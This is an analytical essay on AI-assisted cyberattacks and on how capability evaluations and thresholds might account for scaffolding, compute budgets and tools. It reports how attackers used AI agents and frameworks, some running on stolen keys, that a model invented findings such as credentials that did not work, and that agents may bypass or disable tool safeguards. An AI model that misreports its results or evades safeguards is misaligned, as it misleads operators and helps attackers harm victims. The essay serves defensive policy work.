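Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and approved which data to take. In one example, the model worked on a stage for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

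If people did only 20% of the work, the same staff could run five times as many operations, and at 10%, ten times as many. Both multiples are probably too high, because the group had to build the system first and the model may have done searches that a human team would have skipped. Operators also had to check the model's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen credentials that did not work.

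Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Beaumont's point is compatible with the account, since Anthropic also stressed how ordinary the tools were. Tentler's doubt is harder to settle because Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and published no data that would let outsiders recalculate it. Anthropic also could not see work that the group did without Claude.

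Even if the 80 to 90% figure is right, it does not measure uplift, because there was no control group to show what the attackers would have achieved with the same programs but no model. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same handful of organisations by using more staff, in which case the model saved labour but did not increase the number of intrusions.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The 2025 campaign fits that forecast because people still made the main decisions.

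### From a custom system to a free download

Less than a year later, attackers no longer had to build the connecting software themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some groups had written their own agent frameworks, while others had downloaded free public ones. The public frameworks can be used with any capable model and do much of what the state group's custom software did.

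A French-speaking activist used a public framework against European political parties, media and think tanks, and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 organisations. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected access tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

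Some of these attackers paid nothing for computing. The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys, which let a person use a model at the key owner's expense. Evaluators who base a token budget on what an attacker could afford may therefore set it too low, though a stolen key stops working once its owner notices and cancels it. In one of the criminal cases, a key lasted about three weeks.

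Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Models reduced the labor needed by doing the searching, programming and data processing that had once required a team. People still chose targets, reviewed results and worked out how to make money. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to how much harm an operation does.

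Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse, so the activist's success against a third of the targets is not an average rate. The company also sees only misuse of its own models. Apart from one case of copying a model's outputs, none of that misuse involved its strongest models, which are the closest to the thresholds.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each one for risk from 0 to 100. The share with at least medium risk rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the increase.

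Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The espionage group received the maximum score even though dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffolding, which is plausible, but their argument relies heavily on this one case.

Most of the other accounts had not gone nearly as far. Only 54 of the 832 used a model to move through a network after breaking in, and the most common use was writing malware before the break-in. The score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so an attacker who lacks something essential can still score fairly high. Guru and colleagues say the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

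### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers fixed flaws at record rates in the summer of 2026, but that there was no sign of a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Some caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

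*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency explaining that attackers were using agent frameworks written for authorised security testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to companies' models without permission.

The NCSC said that the weaknesses were not new and that the programs the agents ran gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it said the frameworks gave "an uplift in capability", because agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. An evaluator who examined only the programs would have found no cause for concern, because it was the model that made them more useful, by running them persistently against a large number of targets.

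The NCSC thinks that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, so combining AI with ordinary tools helped attackers far more against neglected systems than against well-run ones. Thresholds such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concern attacks on well-protected systems, so a model that helps only against badly protected ones would stay below them. The total harm could still be large if there are enough badly protected systems.

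The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. That helps defenders, but it also means AI-assisted attacks may be over-represented among the incidents that victims notice and report. Quieter attacks, with or without AI, are more likely to be missing from the record.

Japan has unusually detailed figures on personal data breaches because companies must report them within days. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts reports of breaches caused by unauthorised access.

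| Month of 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October, to the 16th | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. The number of separate attacks may have risen much less, because a company and the contractor handling its data may both report the same attack. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes one attack on a software service in November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than were filed in all of early October. But the count leaves out financial and telecommunications companies, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since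 April* (2026).

AI's share of the rise is also uncertain. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes a belief that AI tools helped with many of the breaches, but gives no number. A victim can often tell how an intruder got in but not whether a person or a model was issuing the commands. The timing matches the NCSC's account, which makes AI a likely contributor, but it does not show that AI caused a fivefold rise.

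### How far behind are the open models?

Developers cannot monitor copies of open-weight models, so their reports rarely include misuse of these models. How capable these models are therefore strongly affects both the danger and how much of it anyone would notice.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on a comparison of two open models with older closed ones, using 70 short tasks and long attacks against mock networks.

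| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Cost, open model | Cost, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 per task | $15.17 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 per task | $12.50 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Mock network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 per run | $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Mock network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months | $1.19 per run | Not given |

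The estimated lag is probably a little too long, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. AISI also treats the mock networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it used fewer of them.

Low prices can make up for weaker performance when an attacker has many possible targets. An attacker with $1,000 could try 11 targets at $85 an attempt, or 840 at $1.19. If the expensive model succeeded against 10% of targets and the cheap one against 1%, the attacker could expect about one success with the expensive model and eight with the cheap one. For an attacker interested in one particular organisation, the better model would usually be worth the money.

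The lag also limits how long a developer can reduce danger by restricting access to a model. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. If the lag stayed the same, open models would match them between August and November. That period overlaps with the rise in attacks, but AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps. The attacks that the NCSC described did not need such a capable model, since they exploited familiar weaknesses.

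### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

Attackers have so far exploited a steady share of published software flaws, about 1.4%, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). One might expect that share to rise if AI greatly increased their ability to exploit flaws. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck says that researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

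Flaws found by AI do not seem to be more useful to attackers than other flaws. An earlier VulnCheck study found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the AI-discovered flaws, and one of the company's researchers concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, July 2026).

The number of exploited flaws can rise even if the share exploited stays the same. Cornelißen gives 48,150 flaws for 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 up to 13 November. If attackers exploited 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 670 to about 1,400. If AI had also made attackers five times as likely to exploit any given flaw, the 2026 number would be about 7,000. The figures are therefore good evidence against a very large multiplier at this step, but not against a doubling.

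The reason may be that attackers did not need more flaws. They were already ignoring more than 98% of those available, so a tool that finds more helps them little unless it also makes flaws easier or more profitable to use.

The share also misses some of what changed in 2026. It counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers use against 10,000 companies counts the same as one they use against a single company. It doesn't measure speed, and Loupia reports that attackers now exploit flaws sooner. It also leaves out many of the weaknesses in the NCSC's account, such as a forgotten key, because they are one organisation's mistakes rather than flaws in a published product, so attacks that use them could multiply while the share stayed at 1.4%.

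Data on breaches suggest a larger effect than the share of exploited flaws does. Verizon's annual report found that attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The percentage could have risen because attackers used each flaw against more victims, with or without AI, or because other ways in, such as stolen passwords, became less common.

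## How could evaluations and thresholds take cheap additions into account?

Researchers and evaluators have suggested seven ways to deal with tests that leave out cheap additions. Some change the test, and others change how a developer uses the result. The suggestions depend on one another, because a cautious threshold is little use if the score comes from a poor test.

### State the assumptions beside the score

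The easiest remedy is for developers to publish, next to each score, the actor they had in mind, the tools and budget they gave the model, and the baseline for comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned much of this into a reporting standard with a three-page template. Under the standard, developers also report what result would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they tried other test conditions.

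The standard includes a made-up model report in which the model scores 47.3% under ordinary conditions, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has more computing power and evaluators keep the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first figure would not know that the same model could score about 16 percentage points higher.

Developers have often left out more basic facts. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. Four did not give the number of participants, and only one released its data.

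Reporting assumptions openly takes little effort, but it does not make them sensible. A developer could meet the standard by stating that it had a wealthy state programme in mind but gave the model only $2 of computing, because the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. Publishing some details could also help attackers, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers show those details privately to an independent body, such as a government safety institute. That body then vouches for them in the report, and everyone else has to trust its judgement.

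### Test at several budgets

Evaluators can also run the same test at several computing budgets and publish the whole curve of scores. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing stops helping a model complete harder tasks. According to McFadyen and colleagues, results at large budgets indicate what wealthy actors could do, while results at small budgets indicate what poorer actors could do.

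Someone has to decide when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

They describe growth as weak if it is below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, growth over the last doubling is weak if it adds less than about 0.3 points. On a set of 100 tasks with five attempts at each, that is 1.5 attempts out of 500, so the curve would count as rising if the last doubling added two successes, but not if it added one. They use this rule only to describe a graph, and it is adequate for that, but a developer deciding on safeguards would need many more attempts.

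A flat curve can also mislead because it reflects only one way of spending the budget. On HealthBench, longer attempts barely helped, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the share of medical conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. On the hard mathematics problems, the same split raised the success rate only from 63% to 65%. The level at which the curve flattens matters too. On AISI's mock network, The Last Ones, one older model stopped improving because it could not get any further, while Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

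Evaluators can compare a curve with an actor's budget more easily if they convert it into cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. A $10 attempt that works 5% of the time costs $200 per success, assuming that earlier failures don't change the chance that a retry works. METR reviews this and other measures in a July 2026 note and adds that the cost should cover everything an attempt uses, including experiments, which in biology could easily cost more than the tokens.

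This remedy is fairly inexpensive for AISI's cyber tasks at the average of about $10 an attempt. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. If each attempt used a billion tokens and cost $1,200, the total could reach $426,000. AISI is therefore developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs, though a forecast could miss tasks that a model solves only after a very long attempt.

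### Give the tools to both groups

To find out what happens when someone connects the model to a specialised program or another model, evaluators have to attach tools an actor could readily get and give the comparison group the same tools. Testing with larger budgets does not show this. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to evaluate AI agents and biological tools in combination. Vaccaro and colleagues would also vary the scaffolding, computing and training given to people who have the model.

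Evaluators can test the model with all the optional tools at once, then remove them one at a time. With ten tools, this takes 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Starting with the full set also reveals jobs that need several tools at once.

This shortcut can also miss important tools. If two of the ten tools do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. A model can make more mistakes when it has many tools, so the full set may not give the best score. Running 11 tests is practical only if a computer can run them, because researchers are unlikely to repeat a laboratory trial with 153 people 11 times.

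Someone still has to choose the ten tools. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that AI agents do not lower barriers equally for everyone, so analysts should concentrate on particular pairings of actor and infrastructure, such as a well-funded group with access to automated equipment. An evaluator could then narrow the choice to tools that ease the bottleneck for that actor. The evaluator may have the wrong bottleneck in mind, and a simple way to check is to publish the list and invite outsiders to propose one or two more tools.

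### Does the danger come from the model or the tool?

If evaluations excluded outside help as a general rule, they would miss many of the complements that matter most. A developer may reasonably ask why its model should be blamed if it is harmless alone and dangerous with a particular program. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their cybersecurity experiments partly because including it would obscure whether the model or the outside source created the risk. That suited an experiment on how far a user could improve a model without help.

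A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how much harm it would prevent by restricting the model while people keep the tool, which is P(both) − P(tool). If this difference is large, restricting the model is worthwhile even if the tool contributes just as much to the harm. If it is close to zero, restricting the model achieves little, and somebody should consider safeguards for the tool instead. The developer can make this decision without dividing the blame between the model and the tool.

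This reasoning fails when several companies offer similar models. Suppose either of two models would raise the chance of success for someone with the wrench from 0.09 to 0.72, and having both adds nothing more. Each company can correctly report that its own model adds nothing, because people could use the other one, yet together the two models add 0.63. If every developer relies on this argument, none of them restricts anything. If each company also published how much its model would add if no comparable model existed, readers could at least see the shared effect.

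Lawyers may divide responsibility differently. Wei and colleagues point out that American liability law may require developers to consider modifications they could have foreseen. By that standard, a developer would find it harder to excuse overlooking a famous free program that thousands of people already connect to AI models than an obscure one that appeared after the model's release.

Evaluators will not soon be able to measure uplift from records of real incidents. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that it is hard to tell how much of an incident is due to AI and how much to people. Public lists of software flaws, for example, usually do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary work, it also becomes harder to find attacks made without AI for comparison. Jackson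 and colleagues think that estimates of uplift may eventually have to come from trials with recruited participants.

### Set the line lower than the level of concern

Evaluators cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet, but developers can allow for such tools by acting before the model reaches the capability level that would worry them, as Anthropic's first policy did with its sixfold buffer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 survey of 166 experts, found strong support for "future-proof" thresholds, with an average score of 1.47 on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty.

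A developer should base the size of the margin on how much its earlier models improved after release. If they typically gained 10 points on a test in the first six months, as users found better tools, then 10 points is a reasonable starting margin for a model the developer will test again in six months. Few developers have published such a record, so most margins would be guesses at first.

Wider margins cause more false alarms. If ten of 100 models would become dangerous once people found the right tools, a developer's rule without a margin might catch six of the ten and wrongly restrict two of the other 90. With a margin, it might catch nine and wrongly restrict 18. In this example, the margin catches three more dangerous models but causes 16 more false alarms, so it is worth having if missing a dangerous model does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as restricting a safe one (16 ÷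 3).

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That is easier to accept for weapons that could kill thousands of people than for ordinary computer crime, where a restricted model might have helped many companies find and fix their own security flaws. A respondent to the public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey described the same trade-off for thresholds on training compute. If the threshold is too low, too many models need scrutiny, and if it is too high, it becomes "a decorative measure".

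The harm from a false alarm also depends on which safeguards it triggers. Identity checks inconvenience users, but withholding a model denies everyone its benefits. Developers can therefore use a wide margin for light safeguards, but should want better evidence before applying severe ones. Open-weight models need a wider margin because nobody can recall them, but the experts disagreed about whether open models should have separate thresholds. Those in the private sector leaned against the idea (−0.42 on average), while the others leaned towards it (0.52).

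Margins are also easy to shrink under commercial pressure. Respondents agreed even more strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds. A developer should publish its margin before the test, because after seeing the score it could find a reason to choose a smaller one.

### A worked decision

A hypothetical case shows how the published assumptions, the budget curve and the margin affect a decision. A developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete half of a set of harmless practice tasks. The developer assumes the actor is a small group with $5,000 to spend on computing. A 10-point margin would lower the threshold from 50% to 40%.

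| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Against a line at 50% | Against a line at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 30% | $6.67 | Below | Below |
| $10 | 42% | $23.81 | Below | Above |
| $50 | 54% | $92.59 | Above | Above |
| $100 | 59% | $169.49 | Above | Above |

If the developer tests only at $2, it records 30% and releases the model with lighter safeguards. Publishing its assumptions does not change that decision, but it gives outsiders grounds to challenge it. They can point out that a group with $5,000 could afford 100 attempts at $50 each, and ask why the developer stopped testing at $2.

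Testing at several budgets changes the decision, because the model crosses the original threshold at $50. Its score also rises 5 points between $50 and $100, or about 17 points per tenfold increase in budget. The curve is still far from flat, so even 59% is a lower bound.

With the margin, the developer would add safeguards after seeing the $10 result and would not need the more expensive tests. But the margin would not help a developer that stopped testing at $2, since 30% is below both the threshold and the lower line set by the margin. The $2 test understates the model's performance by at least 29 points, which is more than a 10-point margin can cover.

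The average cost per success is lowest at $2, but if the group made only short attempts, it would fail at any task that needs a long one. The developer should report the cost for each task as well.

A second model might score 42% at $10 and 43% at both $50 and $100. It would also cross the lowered threshold, although more computing barely improves its score. A developer that saw only the $10 results would have to treat the two models alike. A developer that saw how both models' scores change with spending could justify a narrower margin for the second. Better testing can therefore replace part of the margin, but not the part that covers tools nobody has built yet.

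### Test again when the tools change

A developer could retest an existing model when an important tool or open model is released. This would shorten the time during which an old result is wrong. If tests run every six months, a tool released at a random time goes unexamined for three months on average. If its release triggers a two-week test, the delay is two weeks.

People publish new software every day, so the developer needs a way to decide when to retest. It could retest only when a tool seems to ease a bottleneck it has already identified, or when many people begin using the tool with its models. For digital tasks, rerunning a small automated test is cheap, but another laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would be slow and expensive.

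Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift between human trials. Researchers would take past trials, work out how strongly the measured uplift followed each model's benchmark scores, and use that relationship to estimate the uplift from a new model:

U ~ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Here U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is that score's weight, estimated from past trials. Developers would run a new human trial when the forecast crossed a set level, and occasionally as a check.

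The method suits new models better than new tools. When somebody releases a program that makes an existing model more useful, the model's recorded benchmark scores stay the same, so the forecast doesn't change either. Evaluators would have to rerun the benchmarks with the program attached. Even then, the weights would come from trials in which nobody had the program, and the program might have changed how much a good score helps a person.

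A new tool can also substitute for the model. If a free open model does the same job just as well, the older model's developer may ask to relax its safeguards. It would be reasonable to allow this only after running a new test with the open model in the comparison group and considering whether other developers are making the same argument.

Retesting is worth something even for open-weight models, because a warning can prompt software makers, laboratories and governments to strengthen their own defences.

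### Warn when a bottleneck goes

The highest thresholds describe an actor who can carry out an entire terrible project. Evaluators cannot safely or ethically test the whole project, so they test parts of it. A developer can then cite any missing part as a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, even if the model has made every other part much easier.

Developers have sometimes acted without waiting for a firm conclusion. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model required them. The company made that choice at the time, but intermediate warning levels would turn such choices into advance commitments. A developer would list the main bottlenecks, choose a measurable sign that each one is weakening, and state what it will do when it sees that sign.

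On the second core task in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, only 29 of the 60 people who had AI models and requested materials ended up with a workable approach. A developer could, for example, set a warning level at 48 of 60, or 80%. A later model that reached this level would have largely removed an obstacle people face at the computer, even if few of them could finish the practical work. The developer might then test the practical step more thoroughly and restrict some kinds of advice, but save its strongest safeguards until there was evidence that people could finish the work.

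Warning levels will sometimes cause false alarms, because removing one bottleneck achieves little if another almost always stops the project, as the scarce part does in the washing machine example. Warnings can also come too late if one new model removes several bottlenecks at once. Early warnings should therefore lead mainly to further tests, since little is lost if the alarm is false.

Adding levels also creates more boundaries to dispute. Schuett and colleagues found that respondents broadly agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, but had no settled view on how many tiers there should be. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed that there should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds.

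### Model the whole path to harm

The most ambitious proposal is to estimate the harm itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each one combines four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

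The team first estimated each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and expert review. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two cybersecurity benchmarks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how experts investigate a question, discuss it and then give a best guess and a range for each value. A computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total.

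In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the estimated total risk. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. This matters for thresholds because a test of skill mainly measures the chance of success. If a model and some cheap software raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), but the success rate would rise by only 50%.

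The estimates are uncertain. Nine human experts supplied them for one scenario, and AI models simulating experts supplied the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Their estimates also diverged more as the benchmark tasks became harder, which is where a threshold would need the most precision. The simulated experts gave lower totals and narrower ranges, but the narrower ranges are not evidence of accuracy. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

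Another weakness, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that most current risk models assume their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Experts would struggle to estimate all these relationships, but ignoring them can badly distort the result, as it did in the example of handy and unhandy people repairing washing machines. Flaws in the tests that supply the method's inputs also affect its results. If a benchmark score comes from a small budget without tools, the estimate of harm will start too low.

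Risk models are already useful for comparing steps and finding where experts disagree. For example, if two experts' estimates differ tenfold on the number of attackers but hardly at all on the chance of success, a better benchmark will not settle their disagreement.

### Cheap tools for defenders

Risk models can also include the cheap tools that defenders can buy, which most capability tests leave out. Suppose a new program doubles an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 4%, and a new scanner stops 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded. An attack on a company with the scanner then has a 1.6% chance of success, lower than before either tool existed. An evaluation that counted only the attacker's program would show the risk doubling.

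The benefit depends on who installs the scanner. If half of all companies do, the average chance is 2.8%, and it is higher if attackers can identify the unprotected companies. Defences also change what attackers do next. Jackson and colleagues describe a way to represent defences within a network of causes, but note that such networks cannot directly represent this feedback.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers give trusted users access to powerful tools for defensive work before opening them to everyone. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that Anthropic gave selected parties early access to Mythos, and argues that governments should prepare for a similar jump in biological ability. Early access helps most when defenders can act quickly. A software company may fix a flaw within days, while a hospital may take years to replace old equipment.

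### Guard the chokepoints instead?

Some of the effort that goes into restricting models might do more good if it went into safeguards on physical services. Models and tools are numerous, easy to copy and constantly changing, but many ways of making a biological weapon depend on a few such services. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers request and who they are. If these checks stopped nine in ten dangerous orders, they would cut the chance of success tenfold for anyone who needed those orders, whichever models and tools that person used, so nobody would have to predict the next combination.

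Screening of DNA orders is far from that strong. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current measures as uneven across the industry. A determined customer can look for a supplier with weak screening, so one careless company can undermine much of the protection provided by nine careful ones. NTI welcomed a bipartisan U.S. bill that would require DNA makers to screen orders and verify customers, but reported analysts' concern that matching orders against known sequences may not be enough. AI design tools could produce dangerous sequences that do not resemble known ones. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent tests in which upgraded screening caught some AI-altered sequences, and expects the methods to need continual updating.

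Safeguards inside the tools are weaker still. The Forum reports that AI agents may ignore, bypass or disable them, and recommends coordinating controls across the model, the software around it and the tool. There is no close equivalent to DNA screening for cyberattacks, because attackers do not have to order a scarce material. The nearest equivalent is probably fixing a flaw in a widely used program, which protects every customer who installs the update.

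Chokepoints and model safeguards stop more attempts together than either does alone. If each independently stops 90% of attempts, only 1% get past both. Developers should also consider how well the chokepoints work when they set thresholds. If every DNA maker screened its orders well, a somewhat more capable model would pose the same risk as a weaker one does today, and developers could reasonably raise their biology thresholds. They would have to lower them again if new design tools let people evade the screening.
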